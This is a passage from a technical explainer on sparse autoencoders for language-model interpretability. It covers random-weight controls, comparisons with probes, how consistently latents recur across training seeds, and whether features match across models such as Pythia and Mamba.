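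The edit works, and the direction correctly identifies the language, but the model never determines its language this way. Successful steering is therefore evidence that a direction is useful, but only weak evidence of how the model normally computes. Comparing the edit with edits of the same size in other directions, and using values that occur naturally, can rule out some false explanations.

### Controls with little to find

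A score is more informative if it falls when there is nothing meaningful to measure. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of deliberately restricted dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. In the first, the decoder directions are fixed at random values. In the second, the encoder weights are fixed at random values, which largely determines which inputs activate each latent. In the third, the decoder directions are trained, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Everything else is trained normally.

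The table gives their results for dictionaries of about 74,000 latents. The explained variance row is for JumpReLU, and the other rows are for BatchTopK. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, L0 of 160 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability, L0 of 160 | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
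| Probing with one latent, L0 of 225 | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL, L0 of 160 or more | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 at 160 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests doesn't show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They argue that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a labelled concept by chance. The probing results support this most clearly. A random encoder scored 0.65, only 0.05 below a trained one and equal to the score Karvonen and colleagues report for probing the raw entries of the activation.

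The dictionaries whose directions stay near random are a less convincing control, because they could have learned a substantial part of many features while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with their starting points. A direction can keep that similarity and still reach 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

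Explained variance and RAVEL scores fell considerably when the directions or the encoder were completely fixed, so those measures detect some of what training adds. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK dictionaries on normal Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. To score the feature descriptions, they highlighted tokens in a text and had a language model judge whether the highlighting fit the description.

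In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell to about chance only in another control, which replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise each time the token occurred.

Despite these results, the descriptions may still have been accurate. A network with random weights responds consistently to the word "dog", so a latent that fires on "dog" can be described accurately even though the network hasn't learned anything about dogs.

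Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 if a latent fires on only one token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, it increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it generally stayed lower, and the latents didn't become more complex with depth.

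A high interpretability score shows that a description predicts where a latent fires, but it isn't evidence that the model learned or uses the concept. Comparing the score with a random baseline under the same conditions is more informative than the score alone. A measure such as entropy also helps distinguish latents for abstract concepts from those for single words.

### Ordinary probes and simple directions

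For practical tasks, sparse autoencoders should be compared with the best method that doesn't need a dictionary. The latents are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could still help if they encode that information in a way that makes a classifier easier to train, particularly when labelled examples are few or unreliable.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on 16 or 128 chosen latents and compared them with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the whole activation. To avoid favouring dictionaries by trying many and reporting the luckiest, they used a test they call the "quiver of arrows":

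1. Train every ordinary probe and choose the one that does best on validation data.
2. Repeat the choice with the dictionary probes included.
3. Compare the two winners on separate test data.

When training data was plentiful and balanced, a dictionary probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes among the candidates slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also brought no meaningful average gain when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. When the training data contained wrong labels, dictionary probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison. A higher L0 produced better probes, while width mattered little.

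Some apparent successes disappeared once Kantamneni and colleagues improved the ordinary methods. For example, dictionary probes that combined information from many tokens looked promising at first, but a better ordinary probe did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say this happened repeatedly throughout the project, and they warn that improvements in reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on real tasks.

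Kantamneni and colleagues tested dictionary probes on eight shifts in the data, including changes of language and altered names, and found that they often generalised worse than logistic regression. The opposite might be expected if latents correspond to general concepts and not to quirks of the training examples. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", but its eight latents included one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that another language model ranked as most relevant improved the result by 0.024 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Irrelevant latents were therefore part of the problem, but the remaining latents could also fail on shifted data.

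In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts unlike those in the training data. They said linear probes need little compute and are very effective. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

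*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examines a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the text provided. It selects single latents from Gemma 2 dictionaries using one set of questions, then tests them on other sets alongside linear probes. Korznikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that latents generalise poorly across tasks.

Steering results are similar. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. To steer toward French, for example, one simple method averages the activations on French text, subtracts the average for other text, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this method scored 84.5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a measure that combines whether the answer is in the right language with whether it is relevant.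 The same calculation on dictionary latents scored 42.3.

The difference is large, but it may not be due only to the dictionary, because the layers tried were not the same for both methods. The plain direction worked best at layer 20 and the dictionary at layer 25. A stricter test would compare them at the same layer and select settings the same way for both. Still, someone who wants to control the output language has good reason to try the plain direction before training a dictionary.

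### Looking for concepts nobody has named

All these comparisons start with a concept the researcher already knows. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can't use it to find a concept nobody has thought of. A dictionary produces thousands of candidate concepts without labelled examples. An auditor could search them for unexpected influences on a model's decisions, and a health researcher could look for patterns in text that predict an illness.

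This reply explains why a dictionary may be worth having even if a probe beats it on every labelled task. How much the random controls matter depends on what the dictionary is used for. The health researcher needs a latent that picks out a real pattern in the text, whether or not the model uses it, but the auditor needs to know that the model's decision depends on the concept. Neither an accurate description nor a high probing score can show that dependence.

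The evidence that latents help with discovery is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study that used latents to find unwanted features in a model trained on human preferences, and another that used them to find and remove bias in classifiers. But when they tried using latents to find mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in datasets, simple methods without a dictionary achieved similar results. So latents used for discovery also need to be compared with simpler tools, such as a language model that reads the same texts and proposes explanations.

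A discovered concept can at least be tested like any other. For example, if a latent leads an auditor to suspect that a hiring model reacts to mentions of a particular sport, the auditor can collect examples with and without that sport, train an ordinary probe, and change only the sport to see whether the model's decision changes. If it does, the auditor has evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary.

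## Repeating the training to see which features recur

A latent that looks meaningful may still depend on the random seed used in training. The simplest test is to retrain the dictionary with a different seed and see whether the latent reappears. This should be done before comparing models. If two runs on one model share only 40% of their latents, we learn very little about how two different models differ from finding that they share 35%.

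### Pairing the latents of two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run has no special connection to latent 12 in another. The usual procedure is:

1. Train two dictionaries on the same activations with the same settings but different seeds.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, does this without trying every pairing.
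4. Count the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.7.

A simpler alternative is to take each latent's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. The two methods can give different results, as in this made-up example with three latents per run.

| | Latent P | Latent Q | Latent R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

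The nearest neighbour is P for latents 1 and 2, and R for latent 3. All three similarities exceed the threshold of 0.7, so all three latents seem to recur, although latents 1 and 2 share a counterpart. A one-to-one pairing must also use Q. Latent 3 contributes 0.90 to the total similarity in either case. Pairing 1 with P and 2 with Q gives a total of 2.05, while pairing 1 with Q and 2 with P gives 2.35. The best pairing therefore separates latent 1 from P, the most similar pair in the table, and only latents 2 and 3 pass the threshold.

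Nearest-neighbour matching is better for checking whether a particular latent has a counterpart, while one-to-one pairing is better for checking whether two dictionaries have the same contents. With real dictionaries the choice hardly matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found essentially the same share of matched latents with both methods.

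### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose paired latents between runs once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. They trained TopK dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. With dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30%.

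Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description correctly predicted where it fired 86.5% of the time. Its best available match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

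Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. Their consistency score is the average similarity over the best one-to-one pairing:

score = average of |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)| over all pairs (i, j)

In the example above it is (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.78. On Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries reached about 0.80.

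An average similarity of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 42% are different measures. If 42% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.4, the average would be 0.63. But the measure can't explain the whole gap, because 83% of the pairs that Song and colleagues examined had a similarity above 0.58. Several other differences probably contribute:

- **Width.** Song and colleagues used about 16,000 latents, half as many as Paulo and Belrose used on the same model. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries get wider.
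- **Selection.** Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and reported the one with the highest consistency.
- **Location.** They trained on the model's running activation after a layer, while Paulo and Belrose used the output of one component inside a layer.
- **The encoder.** Their score ignores encoder directions, which the stricter rule also requires to match.

Training length points the other way. Song and colleagues used 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many, and shorter training should reduce the overlap.

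A single average also hides large differences between common and rare latents. In the dictionaries that Song and colleagues trained, latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour is therefore working with the least reproducible part of the dictionary.

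### Which sparsity rule gives the most stable latents

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence for each latent separately. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. A latent's recurrence rate is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a direction whose similarity to it is at least 0.7. The average rate was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Most recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

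The table compares sparsity rules on the same layer at the same width.

| Rule | L0 | Explained variance | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
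| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

L1 dictionaries were by far the most stable. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK. L1 latents still recurred more often when the two methods had nearly equal explained variance (L1 at an L0 of 91, TopK at 32), so worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain the advantage. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise between stability and reconstruction. At the same explained variance of 0.902, a TopK dictionary had 11.8% of its latents in the unstable group, three times as many as the JumpReLU dictionary.

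Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent. Their L1 dictionaries had many latents that almost never fired, which lowered their average consistency. L1 may therefore be stable only when training avoids such latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a modified TopK design improves both stability and reconstruction.

### Groups of latents that recur together

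When a latent doesn't recur, the new dictionary may lack the information it carried, or may represent that information with different directions. The three arrows at 120° illustrate the second possibility. Suppose some activations lie in a plane and are spread evenly in all directions around its centre. One run learns the three arrows, and another learns the same arrows rotated by 60°. Each arrow has a similarity of only 0.5 to its nearest neighbours in the other run, so no latent recurs. But both dictionaries cover the same plane, and by symmetry they have the same loss.

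If the activations formed separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found for the days of the week, the rotated dictionary would usually fit worse and the seed would matter less.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The latents for the 80 recurred in nearly every run, while those for the 20 recurred in about a quarter of the runs.

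GPT-2 shows a similar pattern, though less clearly. The unstable latents used about 60% as many dimensions as the activation has, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The space covered by the unstable latents was also closely matched between runs. However, 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is about 460, and a random subspace of that size would contain 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between runs is expected by chance. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run and did almost as well on other runs, with an F1 of about 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

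The unstable latents had less effect on average. Deleting them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. Their descriptions were often about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable latents more often represented phrases or grammatical roles. A latent with a small average effect can still be important, for example if it represents a rare but dangerous request.

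Pooling several runs can produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the directions from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Its score for probing with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, but its score for targeted probe perturbation fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The method requires several full training runs.

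### When a sparse description is unique

Every run is guaranteed to give the same answer only if the dictionary is unique and each activation has only one description in terms of that dictionary.

The mathematicians David Donoho and Michael Elad gave a condition for the description in 2003. Let μ be the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. A description that uses *k* directions is the only one that sparse if

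k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

With μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so a description with five active directions is unique.

Suppose an activation had two different descriptions, each with at most *k* directions. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2*k* directions that equals zero. Let *w* be the largest weight in this sum, ignoring sign. The other directions have to cancel the one with weight *w*. Each overlaps with it by at most μ and has a weight of at most *w*, so together they can cancel at most (2*k* − 1)μ*w*. If (2*k* − 1)μ is less than 1, this amount is less than *w*, so the activation can't have two such descriptions.

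For the three arrows, μ is 0.5, so the condition covers only one active direction. It can't cover two because the activation (0.5, 0.87) equals both A + B and −C. A sparse autoencoder would rule out −C because strengths can't be negative, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

The condition is also far too strict for real dictionaries. In any arrangement of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, at least two overlap by 0.035 or more. The condition can therefore guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active latents, and the main GPT-2 dictionaries above used 64. Their descriptions may still be unique, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

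The dictionary is harder to recover because training has to find the directions as well as the strengths. Song and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show when any two dictionaries must agree, apart from the order and scale of their directions. The theorem requires perfect reconstruction, no more than *k* active latents per input, only one possible description of each input at that *k*, and data containing a rich enough set of combinations. For a dictionary of 16 latents with three active, that set has 940,800 examples. In a toy test of that size, TopK matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97 after training on only 50,000 examples, so these conditions aren't necessary either. Real dictionaries never reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem can't guarantee that they agree.

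Even if one dictionary were uniquely best, training might not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences in features between seeds to the many local minima of the loss. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that the jumps in TopK's output may make this worse.

### Whether more data helps

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used the strict rule that requires both encoder and decoder to match. These are the shares of latents that matched on Gemma-2-2B:

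| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, so a flat reconstruction curve doesn't mean the directions have settled. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found a larger gap in a small model trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

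The Gemma comparison varies the amount of data but may not vary the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

More data also doesn't remove seed dependence. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues' own theorem explains how this can happen. A run on part of the data will approach the same directions as a run on all of it only if both optimise the same loss, their data represent the same distribution, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique. More data ensures only the second condition. In the example of the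 rotated arrows, the best solution isn't unique, so no amount of data would make the runs learn the same directions.

### Recovering the true strengths

A dictionary can have the right directions and still incorrectly indicate which features are present. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a simplified autoencoder with no offsets or sparsity penalty and the same directions in its encoder and decoder.

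Suppose features A, B and C lie along the three arrows and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each arrow's dot product with another is −0.5, so the readings are:

- A: 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3
- B: 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0
- C: 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3

After the ReLU, only A remains, at less than half its true strength. Cui and colleagues call the loss of B and C "feature vanishing". In a milder case, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, and a third with strength 0.5 has a direction to itself. The readings are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the weakest feature looks like the strongest. This shrinkage comes from interference, so removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent it.

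The encoder causes only part of this error. Equal amounts of A, B and C cancel, so the activation in the first example equals 0.4 A + 0.2 B, and no method could recover the original three strengths from it. A better encoder could at least have detected B.

Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact as features become extremely rare, because almost every input then contains at most one feature, so no other feature interferes with it. The solution is also unique when there are exactly as many latents as features. Both results assume that no two features have a positive overlap. Language models are far from this limit if tens or hundreds of features are active on each token.

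They also give a formula in which the true directions minimise the loss even when features aren't rare. This can't hold as generally as they state it. With a ReLU and a fourth latent, directions pointing left, right, up and down reconstruct every activation in the plane perfectly, while the three true directions produce errors whenever two features occur together. Training would then favour the wrong directions, which makes recovery harder than their theory implies.

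Their remedy is to weight the entries of the activation differently in the loss:

loss = γ₁² (x₁ − x̂₁)² + γ₂² (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

Activation entries that represent mostly one feature get a weight γ near 1, and entries that mix several features get less. At γ = 0.5, an error counts a quarter as much as it would at γ = 1. This is meant to keep the mixed entries, where interference is worst, from dominating what the dictionary learns. Nobody knows how mixed each entry of a real activation is, so Cui and colleagues estimate it from measures such as the entry's variance. They report more interpretable latents in language and vision models.

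The right weights depend on facts about the model that nobody can observe directly. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, used synthetic data in which a network's output layer stretched some directions 100 times more than others. When the features had been created before the stretching, undoing it before training improved the match with the true features from 0.506 to 0.913. In a related test with features created after the stretching, the same correction reduced the match from 0.836 to 0.482. Reweighting can also worsen reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which left fewer latents unstable but made reconstruction much worse.

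### What recurrence can establish

A latent that recurs in nearly every run isn't an accident of the dictionary's starting weights. Recurrence is useful evidence, partly because it passes the random-weights control that automated interpretability failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across runs.

But recurrence doesn't show that a latent is correct, because every run minimises the same loss. In the earlier hedging example, a latent tilted by 17° had the lowest error, so every seed should produce the same tilt. Absorption can recur for the same reason. The TopK results also suggest that choosing L0 by recurrence alone would be risky, because stability was highest at the smallest *k* tested, 32, and a low L0 can make latents mix features consistently. However, Song and colleagues recommend their score for choosing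 *k*, and report that it falls when *k* is too small or too large.

A latent that fails to recur may still be meaningful. Song and colleagues gave a dictionary 160 latents for 80 true features. Its directions matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77 because they used the spare latents differently.

Most of these experiments also used the same training text for every run, often in the same order. A latent that recurs across seeds could still disappear if the dictionary were trained on different text, so supporting a claim about the model itself requires training another dictionary on a second text collection.

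Anyone reporting recurrence should compare it with chance. Two random dictionaries of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions would have nearest-neighbour similarities of about 0.15, and the similarities would be higher in fewer dimensions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports cases with little training data in which reconstruction seemed to have converged but similarity between runs was within 1.5% of the random level. Song and colleagues argue that papers should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity.

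Three or more runs on each model give a reasonable baseline for a comparison between models. The runs need different seeds, and downloaded dictionaries may share one. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope had the same starting point, so similarities between its layers may partly reflect that. The baseline should also use the same measure as the comparison. For example, if latents are paired across models by when they fire, because two models' directions usually can't be compared directly, they should be paired across seeds the same way.

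## Matching features between separately trained models

Universality is the claim that different models learn the same or matching features. If it is true, a researcher who works out what a feature means in one model has also learned something about other models. The word covers three separate claims:

- **The same concepts.** Both models have, for example, a feature for French text.
- **The same arrangement.** The features have similar relations to one another in both models. For instance, both might place the months on a circle.
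- **The same use.** The feature changes the output in the same way, such as by making French words more likely to come next.

Each claim can hold without the others. Two models could both represent the months while only one places them on a circle, and a model could represent that a text is in French without any later layer using the fact. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) claim only weak universality, meaning that similarly trained models share general principles but may implement them differently. The older distinction they use contrasts this with strong universality, in which the models develop the same features and circuits.

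### The case for expecting a match

The usual argument that separately trained models have matching features has three premises: the models learn from similar data, similar data lead to similar representations, and dictionaries find the features in those representations.

Most experiments deliberately compare models trained on similar data. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, the best-studied pair, share a training dataset and a tokenizer. Results for such pairs may not carry over to models trained on different languages or on private data.

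The best-known version of the premise about representations is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models become more alike as they improve, even when they differ in design and one learns from text and the other from images. One proposed cause is that they all learn the same statistic of the data, namely how much more often two things occur together than chance predicts:

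K(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

If "Paris" and "France" occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts, K for that pair is the natural log of 20, or about 3. Some training methods teach a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. With these methods, the dot product of two items' ideal representations equals K for that pair plus a constant, so two ideal models would agree on every dot product.

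*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) raises several objections to this explanation. K may differ between datasets. A representation with a few thousand dimensions can't reproduce a table of billions of values unless that table has an unusually simple structure. It is also unclear why the result should apply to language models, which learn by predicting the next token.

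The trend depends on how one measures it. Huh and colleagues saw it when they compared each input's nearest neighbours in the two models, but only very weakly with another common measure. Bangachev and colleagues cite later work in which the trend disappeared for some measures once the researchers controlled for the models' width and depth.

The premise about dictionaries is the weakest, since two runs on the same model can share only 30% to 42% of their latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a somewhat more favourable result for dictionaries trained on different text collections. It counts two latents as shared only if their directions match and neither matches any other latent. Under this strict rule, 25% to 57% of directions were shared, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard statistical decomposition. Similarity between the texts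 therefore can't explain all of the overlap.

### Why directions can't be compared directly

Cosine similarity is meaningful only within one model. Suppose model 1 represents French text along (1, 0) and legal text along (0, 1), while model 2 uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Model 2 has the same arrangement rotated by 90°. If its later layers use the rotated directions, the two models can behave identically, yet their directions for French have a cosine similarity of 0. The calculation is often impossible because the models have different numbers of dimensions. For example, Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584.

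Bangachev and colleagues propose a formula that separates what models might share from what they don't:

activation = A (Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes the input has, M gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the attributes' directions. In this account, only Z is the same in every model. Directions and strengths depend on the model's design and training, so it is natural to compare when latents fire.

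A researcher can also fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, a method called stitching, and use it to carry directions across. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) applies this to dictionaries for Pythia, Gemma and GPT-2 models. A researcher can instead train one dictionary on several models at once, as in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), where any two models shared roughly 24 of their 32 active latents on the same input.

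### Pairing latents by when they fire

For dictionaries trained separately, the usual procedure is:

1. **Run the same text through both models** and record how strongly every latent fires on every token.
2. **Align the tokens.** This is simple if both models split text the same way. If one model reads "unbelievable" as two tokens and the other as three, the researcher has to combine readings, for example by taking the strongest one in each word. Most studies avoid the problem by choosing models that share a tokenizer.
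3. **Correlate the strengths.** If u and v are the strengths of two latents across all tokens, with means ū and v̄ and standard deviations σᵤ and σᵥ, their correlation is the average of (u − ū)(v − v̄), divided by σᵤσᵥ.
4. **Pair each latent with its best match**, either freely or one to one.
5. **Compare the result with chance and with seeds.** Random pairs show what chance produces. Two dictionaries for one model, and two models of one architecture with different seeds, show how good a match could realistically be.

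The text sample has to be large because many latents fire rarely. If two unrelated latents each fire only once in the sample, and on the same token, their correlation is 1. With tens of thousands of candidates, such coincidences are likely in a small sample. Lan and colleagues used only 22,500 tokens for most of their Gemma comparisons, so a latent that fires once per 10,000 tokens would have fired about twice.

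Splitting can lower the score even when both models represent a concept identically. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens are legal terms, and both models represent "legal term" at strength 1 on exactly those tokens. Model 1's dictionary has one latent for the concept. Model 2's has one latent for contracts, which fires on 64 of the tokens, and another for courts, which fires on the other 36.

| Model 2's latent | Tokens on which it fires | Correlation with model 1's latent |
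|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 64 | 0.80 |
| Courts | 36 | 0.60 |
| Both added together | 100 | 1.00 |

The best match for model 1's latent has a correlation of only 0.80, even though the models are identical in this respect. When one model splits another's latent for a rare concept into pieces, each piece's correlation with the original latent is roughly the square root of the share of the concept it covers, so each of four equal pieces has a correlation of 0.50. The result also depends on which model the search starts from. Starting from model 2, the average best match is 0.70, and with a threshold of 0.7 the courts latent seems to have no partner.

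### A transformer and a state-space model

In a transformer such as Pythia, attention gives each token direct access to every earlier token. A state-space model such as Mamba instead processes tokens in order and, at every step, updates a fixed-size summary called the state.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained an L1 dictionary of 24,576 latents after each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers and Mamba-130M's 24. They then ran both models on a million tokens and recorded each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent at any layer.

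| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of dictionaries for one Pythia model | Dictionary seed | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models | Model seed and dictionary | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | Architecture, model and dictionary | 0.74 |
| Single neurons in Pythia and Mamba | Architecture and model | Near 0 |

More than 30% of the Pythia latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues do not define a correlation below which a latent counts as unmatched, so they do not report what share were unmatched. They report that latents whose best correlation was below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

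The closest matches were mostly simple latents that fire on a single token, such as a prefix or a punctuation mark. Heap and colleagues found that even networks with random weights yield single-token latents, so two such networks reading the same text could match well on them. The matches are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and Wang and colleagues ran no control with random weights.

Latents for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Some of these pairs had the same theme but fired most strongly on different examples. In the formula by Bangachev and colleagues, such models share Z but have different values of M.

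To separate the effect of architecture from that of complexity, Wang and colleagues subtracted each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90% of latents, and near zero for more than 60%. They conclude that those features are present in both architectures. But a latent with a best correlation of 0.1 in both models also has a difference of zero, so the calculation shows only that changing the architecture made matching no harder. The comparison may also slightly favor Mamba, which has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate matches.

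Matched latents tended to be at the same relative depth in both models, so a latent in Pythia's sixth layer usually matched one around Mamba's twelfth. Repeating the comparison with RWKV, another non-transformer architecture, gave similar but slightly lower correlations.

### The same task in both models

Wang and colleagues also looked at how Mamba performs induction, or continuing a repeated sequence. For example, after "Mary Jones" has appeared in a text, a model that reads "Mary" again should predict "Jones". In a transformer, one attention head copies information about "Mary" to the position of "Jones". When "Mary" appears again, a later head uses that information to find the position and copy "Jones" into the prediction.

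Mamba has no attention heads, so they located the mechanism by path patching. They ran the model on a text with a different second name, copied one part of its internal state into the original run, and measured how much the score for the correct name fell. Replacing the state at layer 17 lowered the score by about 8 to 10, while no other layer changed it by more than about 2.2. Further patching showed that a step which mixes a few neighbouring tokens combines the two names and writes them into the state one token after "Jones", a delay they couldn't explain.

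Both models therefore store the second name together with the one before it and retrieve it when the first name returns. This is good evidence that the models share an algorithm for one simple task. It is little evidence that matched latents have the same function, because the patching replaced parts of the models rather than individual latents.

### Whether the features are arranged alike

Lan and colleagues put the decoder directions of the paired latents in two tables, one for each model, and compare the tables using two measures that rotation doesn't affect.

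Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then takes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Suppose three directions lie at 0°, 50° and 120° in one model and at 0°, 70° and 120° in the other. The first and third directions are furthest apart in both models, but the closest pair is the first and second in one model and the second and third in the other, so the score is 0.5. Rotating all three directions in either model by the same angle wouldn't change the score.

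Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each table to its main axes of variation, then finds the combinations of axes that correlate most closely across the two models and averages those correlations. It is less strict, because it can give a high score even when one arrangement is a stretched version of the other.

Before scoring, they discarded latents that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding; pairs that shared none of their five strongest tokens; pairs with a correlation below 0.1; and cases where several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of pairs. The table gives some of the results, with a dash where there is no comparable figure.

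| Models and layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
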